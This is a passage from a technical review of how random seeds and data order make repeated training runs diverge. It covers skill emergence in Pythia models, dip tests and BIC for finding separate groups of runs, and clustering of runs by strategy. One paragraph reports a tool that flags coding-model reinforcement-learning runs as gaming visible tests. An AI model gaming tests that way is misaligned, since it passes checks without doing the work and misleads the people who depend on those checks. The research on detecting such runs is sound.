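All ten runs learned the task at both 160 million and 410 million weights, but at smaller sizes some runs never did. Runs of the same size learned it at widely different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run the paper plots, the probability of the correct token stayed very low until just before the skill appeared, then rose sharply between two checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so a pass/fail threshold didn't cause this jump either.

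Other skills had different odds of being learned. Even small models learned early to complete a word fragment that had already appeared in the text. In a harder task, the model must work out who receives something, as in a sentence where John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. Models of around 124 million weights often lack this skill in most runs.

The perfect success rate of the 410-million-weight models also depends on the prompt. In a follow-up, Baherwani and colleagues tried several versions of the repetition task and kept only the seven of ten runs that could do all of them. Within a single run, the skill also appeared at different times for different versions, so they used one prompt for their main results.

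To find out what changes inside a model when a skill appears, they compared the first checkpoint that had it with the one just before. Each attention head computes a pattern that determines how much it draws on each earlier position in the text. The researchers gave both checkpoints the same prompt and copied one head's pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaving everything else in the earlier model alone. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 that did most to raise the probability of the right answer. (They left out heads that had simply come to attend more to the first token, a common habit of attention heads that reveals little about the task.)

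Copying the attention patterns of all 16 heads at once closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. For repetition, two kinds of head mattered together, one that attends to the previous token and one that finds the item to copy. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do most of the rest of the computation, but its heads did not yet attend to the right tokens.

The 16 heads were chosen from many for their performance on the same prompt used to judge them, so some improvement was expected. A better check is whether the same heads matter for other prompts. In the seven qualifying runs, the heads chosen for different versions of the task overlapped nearly five times as much as random choices would on average, though only 1.4 times as much in one run.

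These experiments explain what a run gains when it learns a skill, but not why one seed gains it at step 20,000 and another never does. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences to initial weights, but the runs also received their training text in different batches, so either could be the cause.

### Why the same runs look stable on broad tests

Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained most of these fifty models, concluded that pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is largely stable across seeds. The two exceptions in their accuracy results were seeds 3 and 4 of the model with 410 million weights. In both runs, the training loss spiked and accuracy ended more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Statistics computed from the weights of these runs diverged from those of the others long before their scores dropped. But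 the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final scores reliably, and stopping a bad run that late would save little computation.

These two runs failed as a whole rather than lacking one skill. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports similar failures among eight runs of a language model that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Ordinary training loss is enough to detect such failures.

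Differences in testing could explain why one team found that results were stable across runs while the other found that they depended on luck. Differences between models cannot, since both teams studied the same Pythia runs. Van der Wal and colleagues averaged over hundreds or thousands of questions, while Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt at a time. If every run had an even, independent chance of getting each question right on a 1,000-question test, about half the runs would score 100% on any single question and the rest would score 0%. But their total scores would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, so the runs would look nearly identical.

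Two training runs can reach the same score while getting different questions right. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to the weights of a small model (77 million weights) at step 2,000, then trained the altered and unaltered copies on identical batches. On 200 questions about everyday physical situations, the two copies gave different answers to 28, but both scored exactly 56.0%. Because each question has two options, the altered copy must have gained 14 correct answers and lost 14. The same change at step 4,000 altered no answers. When the team continued training a finished model with about 1.5 billion weights, similar disturbances changed fewer than 0.5% of answers on this test.

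A model's answer can change without a change in its skill. Liu and colleagues trace many of the differences to cases where the model was almost undecided, so a small change was enough to reverse its choice. The moderate agreement between seeds that van der Wal and colleagues found on individual questions could have the same cause, so it is weaker evidence of distinct groups than a skill whose probability jumps from near zero in some runs and never rises in others.

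Narrow tests do not always divide runs into distinct groups, either. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a narrow task with repeated names, on which models do worse than chance for part of their training. All nine of the 160-million-weight runs tested show this dip, and their lowest accuracies range from 14.7% to 36.3%. Some narrow skills also appear at fairly predictable times. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model predict that the same continuation will follow. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), these heads appear after about 800 to 20,000 updates, depending on the training settings. A formula that uses only the batch size and the length of text the model reads at once accounts for about 97% of the variation in timing.

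Runs can split into groups on a broad test too. MMLU has thousands of questions, but the reset Qwen models split on it because every question requires the same answer format. Differences in breadth explain much of the disagreement between the two Pythia studies, but breadth alone doesn't make an average stable. An average is stable when many separate skills contribute to it, and can be very unstable when most of the questions depend on one skill that a run may or may not learn. A test also splits runs only if some of them can learn the skill and others can't. On four of the eight question sets that van der Wal and colleagues used, models of every size scored no better than chance, so those sets could not have revealed a skill that only some runs had.

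### How far a reset layer stands in for a new run

The MMLU experiment is the only one of these with large groups of runs and models above a billion weights, so it matters whether resetting part of a model resembles training a new one. One difference is that all 80 copies inherited the same lower layers, with the same knowledge and ways of representing text. Independent runs have to develop these separately, and Kwok and colleagues found with image classifiers that small differences have their largest effect early in training.

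Experiments on Pythia models suggest that sharing initial weights still makes models more alike after pre-training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained one model to favour a particular animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model often picked up the preference. When both models came from the same pre-training run, the second model's preference exceeded that of every comparison model in 97% of trials. This fell to 47% when the two runs shared initial weights but used a different data order, and to 19% when both differed. The reset Qwen copies share far more than initial weights, so they probably show less variety than independent runs would.

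Resetting could also exaggerate the differences, because it damages a finished model and then retrains it on only a small amount of data. Some copies may fail to recover a skill that nearly every full pre-training run would eventually learn. The two biases have opposite effects, and the experiment can't show which is larger. The share of failures at the 10% mix is therefore weak evidence of how often a newly trained model of the same size would fail.

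The experiment does establish that the random starting weights in a small part of a network can determine whether the model shows a skill, even when everything else is the same. The grammar models and the Pythia runs provide some of the missing evidence because they trained from scratch, but these models are much smaller. Baherwani and colleagues also acknowledge that their Pythia results cover only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion weights.

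### Repeated runs of larger models

The largest set of independent runs above a billion weights comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing only the initial weights. The models' final scores were close. On a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the average was 70% and the standard deviation across the ten models was 0.12 percentage points. On 164 programming problems, the standard deviation was 1.75 points.

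On standard MMLU, all ten models were still near chance, averaging 25.9%. When the researchers removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer, the average rose to 37.5%. The models had some of the knowledge but had not learned to answer by letter, a format problem similar to the one that divided the Qwen copies.

Madaan and colleagues stopped the ten runs after 210 billion tokens. They trained one larger model, with 13 billion weights, for longer, and its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous measure. The ten runs ended too early to show whether different seeds reach that jump at different times. Their MMLU scores agreed closely, but none of the ten models had learned the skill yet.

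Work from 2026 adds repeated runs, but few at a time:

- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trains a 3-billion-weight model with three seeds. Average scores on a broad set of tests were 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%, while scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeats reinforcement learning on coding problems with three seeds. The standard deviation was 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion.
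- *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapts language models to recognise speech. Across six seeds, the error rate on recordings like those in training varied by 0.04 points, but on a different collection of recordings it varied by 8.57. With three seeds of an 8-billion-weight model, the figures were 0.06 and 2.66.

The speech results fit the pattern in the question-formation experiment, where runs that do equally well on familiar cases perform differently on unfamiliar ones. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a similar split in a 35-billion-parameter model trained further with three seeds. Across the seeds, the share of replies that never gave the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, while the language and length of the model's reasoning hardly changed.

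None of these sets is large enough to show whether the runs form groups. Any three points can look like two close together and one apart. Agreement among three runs is also weak evidence, because if one run in five lacked a skill, three seeds would all have it about half the time. The speech, reinforcement-learning and low-resource-language experiments also start from pre-trained models, so they don't test variation from pre-training.

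Cost is the main obstacle to repeating language model runs with different seeds. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random initial weights and data order can shift accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points in models with 1.3 billion weights. In a later part of the series, which covers 64 new models with up to 8 billion weights, Allen-Zhu (2026) puts the price of one 8-billion-weight run at roughly $100,000, so 80 repetitions would cost about $8 million. Instead of repeating seeds, Allen-Zhu trained each design at two or three learning rates, which tests whether a conclusion holds across learning rates but doesn't isolate the effect of chance.

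One task in that study would have been a good place to look for a split between runs that learn a skill and runs that don't. The model reads three people's birth years, then three statements that each say someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and must give the birth year of a person in the second group. Guessing gives 33% accuracy. Nearly all the models scored near that level, but the 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. Every run used the same seed, so we can't tell whether another 8-billion-weight run would have mastered the task or learned none of it.

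## Plotting every run and testing for separate groups

Researchers who have repeated a training recipe can plot every run before they calculate anything. The plots show where separate groups might be, and statistical tests estimate how easily chance could have produced the same pattern.

### One line per run

The simplest plot has training time along the bottom, the score up the side and a separate line for each run. For the ten hypothetical runs that jump at steps 1,000 to 10,000, it shows ten near-vertical rises instead of the ramp that their mean produces. It also shows whether any run loses a skill after gaining it, which a plot of final scores can't show.

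Even when every run is plotted separately, smoothing can make a sudden jump look gradual. Many plotting tools replace each point with an average of nearby points to make noisy lines easier to follow. A moving average over five checkpoints turns a jump from 0% to 100% into 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

Many papers plot only the mean and a shaded band around it. At step 5,000, when five of the ten runs score 0% and five score 100%, a band of one standard deviation around the mean covers the whole scale. A band of one standard error covers roughly a third to two-thirds, and no run lies inside it. With 100 runs split the same way, the standard-error band would shrink to about five points either side of 50%, and a reader could easily mistake that for agreement between runs.

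Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed how misleading such averages can be in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two sets of five and plotted each set's mean. The two curves were so clearly separated that a reader could have taken them for different algorithms. A t-test, which compares two means in light of the spread in the data, gave p = 0.0016. Some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs, or only the best few from a larger number.

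The experiment is a good reason to distrust five-run averages, but it isn't evidence of two kinds of run. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some of them put most of the better runs in one group, whatever the distribution looks like. Plotting each of the ten runs as its own line would show whether they form two clusters or spread evenly.

### Dots, histograms and cumulative curves

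A dot plot shows each run's final score as one dot, shifted slightly sideways where dots would overlap. For example, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports a mean of 0.214 over seven seeds on a measure of how much a small added network can learn from a language model's internal state. Four of the seven values are near 0.185 and three are near 0.251, so a dot plot would show two separate groups.

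Plotting each run as a dot is most useful when there are few runs. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite reinforcement-learning algorithms and kept the versions that trained the best agents. On a task where a robot arm must pick up an object and place it, one rewritten algorithm scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three seeds. A reader who saw only the mean of 965 couldn't tell that two of the three runs failed completely.

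Another of their tasks, MountainCar, shows how much an average over three runs can vary. The car is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. It loses a point at each time step and an attempt ends after 200 steps, so a run that never reaches the top scores −200. With three seeds, the rewritten algorithm failed twice and averaged −178.6. With ten seeds, it averaged −144.9. Eight runs reached the top, scoring between −153.9 and −120.6, and two scored −200. If the true success probability is 0.8, about one in ten sets of three runs will contain two or more failures. The original algorithm failed with all ten seeds, so the rewritten one is still clearly better.

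A histogram counts the runs in each range of scores, and the choice of ranges can create or remove a gap. With bars 50 points wide, the MountainCar histogram has three runs between −200 and −150 and seven between −150 and −100. The gap disappears because the slowest successful run is in the same bar as the two failures. With bars 20 points wide, the counts are two, zero, two and six, so the gap is visible. Very narrow bars would give almost every run its own peak.

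Smoothed histograms have the same weakness, because someone has to choose how much to smooth. Course notes from MIT (2015) discuss a smoothed plot from a textbook with five apparent peaks. Only one is statistically significant, and one of the others reflects about two data points.

A cumulative curve avoids the choice. Its height at any score is the share of runs at or below that score. The MountainCar curve jumps to 20% at −200, stays flat until −153.9 and then climbs to 100%. A long flat stretch between two climbs indicates a gap in the scores, and the curve's height there is the share of runs in the lower group.

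Cumulative curves from several checkpoints help distinguish slow runs from failed ones. The flat stretch gets lower at each checkpoint if the low-scoring runs are catching up, and stays at the same height if they have stopped learning. Researchers should choose the checkpoints before they see the results, since a search through 154 checkpoints may well find a gap that is only noise.

### Aligning runs on the moment they improve

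When runs learn at different times, researchers can shift each curve sideways so that they all improve at the same point on the plot before averaging them. Psychologists call the result a backward learning curve. Smith and Ell used this method on their 50 simulated learners and recovered the sudden jump that the ordinary average had blurred. In two experiments where people learned a rule for sorting images, the aligned curves rose by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next.

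But the alignment can exaggerate a leap. Smith and Ell dated each person's improvement to the start of a long run of blocks with at least 83% correct. The block just before that point must be below 83%, or the run would have started earlier. Unlucky blocks therefore end up just before the point and lucky ones just after it, which can create a step even if ability never changed. Smith and Ell simulated 676 learners with known abilities and found almost no exaggeration for changes as large as those in their experiments, because people who are close to guessing rarely score 83% by luck.

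Researchers can run the same check on models by simulating runs that improve gradually, adding the test's noise, and aligning the runs. They can also use half the test questions to find when each run improves and plot the scores on the other half, so that luck on the first half doesn't affect the plotted scores.

Runs that never improve have no point to align on, so they drop out of the aligned plot. If four runs in ten learn a skill, the plot shows four clean jumps and omits the six runs that failed. The number of omitted runs has to appear beside the plot.

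### Hartigan's dip test

A gap between two clusters of dots could be luck. The most common test for more than one peak is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced. It works on the cumulative curve:

1. Sort the scores and draw their cumulative curve.
2. Consider every cumulative curve that a population with a single peak could have. Such a curve gets steeper up to the peak and shallower after it.
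3. For each of these, find the largest vertical distance from the curve of the data. The smallest of these largest distances is the dip.
4. Draw many random samples with the same number of scores from a uniform distribution, in which every score in a range is equally likely, and calculate the dip of each.
5. The p-value is the share of those random samples whose dip is at least as large as the one observed.

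In symbols, if *F* is the cumulative curve of the data and *G* is any single-peaked one,

dip = smallest over *G* of (largest over *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|).

Suppose six of ten runs score almost exactly 5% and four score almost exactly 80%. The data curve then has two steps, of heights 0.6 and 0.4. A single-peaked curve can rise that suddenly in only one place, so the closest one matches the taller step and passes through the middle of the shorter one. It misses by half the shorter step's height, so the dip is 0.2. For two very tight groups, the dip is always half the smaller group's share, so it can't exceed 0.25. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic; Handout I* (2015) shows that three different scores always have a dip of 1/6, so the test needs at least four runs.

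The dip that marks the 5% significance level falls as the number of runs, *n*, grows. MIT gives an approximation, fitted to samples of 500 to 5,000:

5% point ≈ (0.5459 − 0.3381/√*n*) / √*n*.

At *n* = 100 the formula gives 0.0512, and a simulation in the R Project (2024) package for the test gives 0.0509. At *n* = 10 the formula gives about 0.139, but this is only a rough guide because *n* = 10 is far below the range used to fit the formula. The dip of 0.2 in the example is well above 0.139.

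The MountainCar runs have a dip of 0.10, which is far from significant. Two of the ten runs ran out of time instead of reaching the top, which is plainly a different outcome, but two failures are too few for the test to detect a separate group. A high p-value from a small set of runs is therefore not evidence that only one group exists.

The test assumes that the runs are independent and nothing about the shape of the distribution beyond its number of peaks. Skew does no harm. In the R Project's own check, 301 heavily skewed values with one peak gave p = 1. Other features of the data can cause trouble:

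- **Few runs.** Uniform samples have unusually large dips for single-peaked data, so the bar is high. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of animal ornaments, calls the test excessively conservative in small samples. It proposes drawing the random samples from the single-peaked distribution that best fits the data, which makes the test more sensitive.
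- **Groups that overlap.** Two equally large, bell-shaped groups with the same spread have two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Closer groups merge into a single peak, and the dip test can't find them.
- **Scores bounded at 0% and 100%.** As with pass-or-fail scoring, runs that differ only by degrees can pile up at both ends and give the scores two real peaks. Rescoring by loss, as Zhao and colleagues did, helps to check for this.
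- **Very many scores.** Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, point out that in large samples even trivial bumps become significant. This rarely matters for training runs, but it can when a researcher tests thousands of individual answers.

### Fitting one group and two

Another approach is to fit two models to the scores and compare them. The first model is a single bell curve with two parameters, its mean and standard deviation. The second combines two bell curves and has five parameters, which are the mean and standard deviation of each curve and the share of runs that belong to one of them. A computer fits each model by finding the parameter values that maximise the likelihood, which is how probable the observed scores are under that model.

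Two curves nearly always fit better than one because they are more flexible. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for this flexibility:

BIC = (how many numbers the model fits) × ln *n* − 2 × ln(likelihood).

A lower BIC is better. With ten runs, the two-group model's three extra parameters add 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9, to its BIC. If four runs score around 80% and six around 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 points in each group, the two-group model fits so much better that its BIC is still about 30 lower. By convention, a difference above 10 counts as very strong evidence.

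Unlike the dip test, this method can find groups that overlap, and it estimates their sizes and means. However, it assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve. If the scores form one skewed group, two curves may fit better than a single curve because one covers the bulk of the scores and the other covers the tail. Fitting a single skewed distribution as a third candidate helps avoid mistaking skew for two groups.

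The method can fail when scores are bounded. The two failed MountainCar runs both score exactly −200, so narrowing a bell curve centred there raises the likelihood without limit. The BIC would then favour two groups by an arbitrarily large margin. The same can happen when several runs score exactly 0% or 100%. Researchers can prevent this by setting a minimum width for the curve, such as the test's margin of error, or by modelling the number of correct answers instead of the percentage.

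With few runs, the fitted values are also unreliable. Estimating five values from ten runs leaves only two runs per value, and the BIC relies on an approximation that holds for large samples.

### A computer-use agent trained ten times

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, applied both methods to a 35-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots of websites and chooses where to click. On a copy of a job site, the model almost never clicked the filter for remote jobs because it misread the filter as already on. The researchers trained it further to correct this, then measured how often it clicked the filter on 21 test screens.

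An early attempt succeeded on none of 14 tries, and a draft of the paper concluded that training could not fix the problem. Five repeats then scored 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. The dip test on these five runs gave a dip of about 0.14 (p = 0.38). With five runs, the dip must reach about 0.18 to be significant at the 5% level, and MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012) proves that the dip of five different scores can never exceed 0.2, so only two extremely tight groups could have produced a significant result.

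With ten runs, the dip test's p-value fell to 0.07. The paper describes this as rejecting a single peak, but it misses the usual 5% level. The two-group model had a BIC 13 lower than the one-group model, with 40% of runs scoring around 9% and 60% around 80%. That looks like much stronger evidence than the dip test, but several of the low scores are close to zero, where the bell-curve assumption is least reliable. Together, the results suggest two groups but don't establish them. They do refute the draft's conclusion, because several runs learned to click the filter on most screens.

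Sahu and Pandey also asked where the differences between runs came from. For each of three website tasks, they collected three separate batches of training data and trained on each batch with eight seeds. The table shows their standard deviations converted into shares of the total variance.

| Source of variation | Stopping after an order | Filling in a form field | Clicking the remote filter |
|---|---|---|---|
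| Batch of training data | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Unexplained differences between runs | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Seed | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Choice of test screens | 23% | 35% | 7% |
| Repeating the test on the same model | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The seed accounts for at most a tenth of the variance. Unexplained differences account for more than the seed does on every task, and one configuration that scored 5% on the filter task scored 86% when the researchers retrained it without changing anything. The 48% attributed to training data is uncertain because it is based on only three batches. A later section covers models that estimate several sources of variance together.

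How researchers vary the data can also affect how many runs fall into the low group. Three of ten runs on freshly collected batches scored below 10%, compared with none of 24 runs on different subsets of a single batch. Some of the low runs may therefore have scored poorly because their batch contained few useful examples, rather than because of an unlucky seed.

Sahu and Pandey summarise the ten runs with an interquartile mean of 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81%. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so one extreme result hardly affects it. This makes it a sensible summary for a single group with a few outliers.

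With two groups, the interquartile mean has the same fault as other averages. Here, 56% lies in the gap between 9% and 80%. In the hypothetical recipe where successes score 80% and failures 5%, the interquartile mean is 27.5% at a success probability of 0.4, a score that no run gets. At a success probability of 0.2 it is 5%, the same as if no run succeeded, because all the successes are in the top quarter, which it discards. For a dangerous skill, that is worse than the ordinary mean, which would rise to 20%.

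### Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs depends on the claim. By Sahu and Pandey's calculation, five or fewer are enough to show that their training works at all. Telling apart two recipes whose means differ by 18 points, when scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, takes about 46 runs of each. Showing that runs form two groups needs its own calculation, which a researcher can do by simulation before training anything:

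1. Decide on the smallest group worth detecting, such as one run in five.
2. Guess the mean and spread of each group, from a few trial runs or from earlier work.
3. Have a computer draw *n* imaginary runs, assigning each to a group at random and giving it a score from that group.
4. Apply the dip test, and repeat the draw several thousand times. The share of draws with p below 0.05 is the test's power, the chance that it will detect the groups.
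5. Increase *n* until the power reaches an acceptable level, often 80%, and fix that number before training starts.

The last step matters because a researcher who adds runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 will find two groups too often.

If the groups have almost no internal spread, the result of each draw depends only on how many runs land in the smaller group. The answer that the simulation would approach can then be calculated exactly from the binomial distribution. These figures use the approximate 5% points given earlier:

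| Runs | Fewest runs needed in the smaller group | Power if it has 40% of runs | Power if it has 20% | Power if it has 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 82% | 32% | 7% |
| 16 | 4 | 93% | 40% | 7% |
| 40 | 7 | over 99% | 71% | 10% |
| 100 | 11 | over 99% | 99% | 42% |

Spread within the groups lowers these numbers. For example, the groups might each have a standard deviation of 3 points, with means 75 points apart. When three of ten runs fall in the smaller group, the dip is then about 0.14, right at the 5% critical value, so the 82% in the top row falls to around 70%.

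*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a paper on a set of multi-agent test environments, calls the dip test usable with at least 10 runs and comfortable with at least 16. The table supports this for groups of similar size, but not when the smaller group is only one run in five. The paper allows a claim of two groups only if p is below 0.05, which is a reasonable guard against speculation provided every score is still published. The paper also suggests pooling runs from different reward settings to get a larger sample. This is risky because a difference between the settings can itself produce two peaks.

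Few developers can afford 40 runs of a large model. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-weight models, and a dip test on that many runs would have only a one-in-three chance of detecting a group that makes up 20% of runs, even if all the runs in each group had the same score. For a dangerous skill, though, a developer can act without a significant dip test, because one run that reliably has the skill proves that the recipe can produce it. A small set of runs may still miss a rare group.

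## Grouping runs by the strategy they learned

Sorting runs by score can't separate runs that reach the same score in different ways. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that produces the answer. On new examples like those in training, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

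The swapped sentences come from HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This gives the right answer for some HANS pairs and the wrong answer for others, so a model that relies on it scores near 100% on the first kind and near 0% on the second. The 100 models averaged 96% on the pairs where the shortcut works. On the pairs where it fails, they scored between 5% and 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

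### Why training leaves the strategy open

A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Training selects for low error on this kind of data, so it doesn't favor either of two strategies that give the same answers there. Small random differences, such as in the initial weights, then determine which one a run learns.

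Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that affects every run. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training photographs, so any accurate model would have learned to use it. With underspecification, some runs fail on unfamiliar cases and others don't, so researchers can detect it by changing only the seed and checking whether scores on those cases spread out. D'Amour and colleagues found such spreads in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

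In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small transformers to answer questions about the current value in a document. Each document gives one value several times, then replaces it with a new value given only once. Two strategies, "take the latest value" and "take the rarest value", give the same answer in every training document. All 75 runs, three seeds for each of 25 versions of the data, reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

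To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the new value appeared many times and the old one once. They counted how often the edit shifted a model's odds towards the old value, as the rarity rule predicts. In one version, this happened in 9.8% of documents with one seed, 47.7% with another and 97.7% with the third. The standard error was about 2.5 points, so the differences are real. But the run at 47.7% followed neither rule consistently, so underspecification doesn't always sort runs into clear groups.

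### Grouping by answers to diagnostic tests

The most direct way to group runs is to test them on questions for which different strategies produce different answers. The grouping method takes a table of these answers, with one row per run and one column per question, and assigns each run a group label.

1. List the strategies that would work on the training data, and write questions on which they disagree.
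2. Give every run the same questions and record each answer, or the probability the model gives it.
3. Measure how far apart each pair of runs is, for example by the share of questions they answer differently.
4. Group the runs that are close together, then look for the rule that best matches each group's answers.

An experiment with brackets shows why individual answers are worth keeping. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The test strings had equal numbers but bad nesting, like "())(". A model that only counts accepts them all and scores 0%, while one that checks nesting rejects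 them all and scores 100%.

Eighteen models formed a third group because they gave nearly identical answers, although their scores of about 55% looked like guessing. They accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, and about 55% of the test strings began with a closing one. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have wrongly accepted half the strings they should reject.

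The method can miss a strategy if no question separates it from the others. Turning distances into groups can also mislead. Li and colleagues used t-SNE, which draws a flat map with similar models close together. The map preserves close neighbours better than long distances, so empty space on it is weak evidence of a real gap between models.

Simpler rules can put the boundary in an arbitrary place. *hacktrace* (2026) sorts reinforcement-learning runs of a coding model by the difference between how often its programs pass the visible tests and how often they pass all the tests. A large difference suggests the model has learned to game the visible tests. In one group of ten seeds, a run with a difference of 0.333 counts as cheating and one with 0.250 as honest. The only wide gap in that group is between 0.333 and 0.850, and a cut-off placed there would have counted the 0.333 run as honest.

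### Grouping by weights

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, grouped the 100 BERT models without using diagnostic questions. Their inputs were each model's final weights and a sample of 512 familiar examples. For each pair of models, A and B, they blended the weights in different proportions:

blend = α × weights of A + (1 − α) × weights of B.

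They moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss of each blend. If two models have learned similar solutions, the blends usually work about as well as the originals. If the loss rises in between, there is a barrier. Its height is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses of A and B:

barrier height = largest over α of [loss of blend − (α × loss of A + (1 − α) × loss of B)].

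Barrier height can miss a hump in the middle of the line. If the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, no blend is worse than the original models, so the barrier height is zero. But the loss still climbs from 0.2 to 0.5 and falls back between the second and fourth points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any stretch of the line, or 0.3 in this example.

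Spectral clustering groups the models, using the convexity gap as the distance between each pair. It represents the models as a network in which closer models have stronger links. It then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing these links to give each model coordinates, placing strongly linked models near each other. A standard method such as k-means can then divide the models into groups based on their coordinates. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each model to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its models. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

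The 100 models split into clusters of 88 and 12. On the HANS questions where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the small cluster averaged 9.6% and the large one 30.1%. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the small cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the large cluster take account of its grammar. Models in the large cluster tended to use a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause within it, so they would infer from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

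By the variance rule given earlier, the difference between the two clusters' averages accounts for only about 29% of the variation in those HANS scores. The large cluster has a standard deviation of 11 points, and the best model in the small cluster scored about 16%. If scores in the large cluster follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its models scored that low too. A low score alone therefore doesn't show which cluster a model belongs to.

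Results on two other tasks are weaker. One hundred models trained to recognise duplicate questions also formed two clusters, but the clusters' average scores on a diagnostic test were close, at 0.436 and 0.424. The clusters differed more on familiar questions than on diagnostic ones, relative to the spread within the larger cluster, so they may partly reflect general quality. On a test of English grammar, 47 of 48 models formed one cluster and the other model fell outside it.

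Juneja and colleagues also found signs that cluster membership settles during training. They compared the duplicate-question models at three stages and saw that models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. Some models in the weaker cluster drifted towards the other, but these were close to the boundary. A researcher might therefore be able to predict a run's final strategy before training ends. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from runs the researchers had already grouped, and they left developing a prediction method to future work.

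The method works best when all the runs start from the same trained model. Two networks trained from scratch can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order, and blending their weights then mixes unrelated neurons. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that smooth straight-line blends usually require either shared early training or a step that matches up the neurons. Recent uses rely on shared early training. For example, *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) blends English and other-language versions of the same base model to see whether skills learned in English carry over.

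Compute is another limit. Comparing all 4,950 pairs among 100 models took 114 hours of GPU time, and doubling the number of runs would roughly quadruple that. Ordinary distance between weights produced similar clusters in the BERT experiments and takes much less compute, so it is worth trying first.

### Grouping by the course of training

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) grouped runs by how their weights changed during training. It used a hidden Markov model, which describes a process as moving between a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical measurements and probabilities of moving to the other states.

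For each of several tasks, Hu and colleagues trained 40 runs with different seeds. At each checkpoint they took 14 measurements of the weights, such as their overall size, average and variance, and they put all the measurements on a common scale. They fitted the hidden Markov model to the measurements from 80% of the runs and used the rest to choose the number of states, with the same BIC that penalises extra groups. The model assigns a state to every checkpoint, which gives each run a path through the states, and the paths together form a map of training.

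One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The fastest runs went straight from the starting state to the one with low error, while slower runs passed through one or two others. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if it meets two conditions:

- some runs learn the task without visiting it, and
- runs that spend a larger share of training in it take longer to learn, according to a linear regression.

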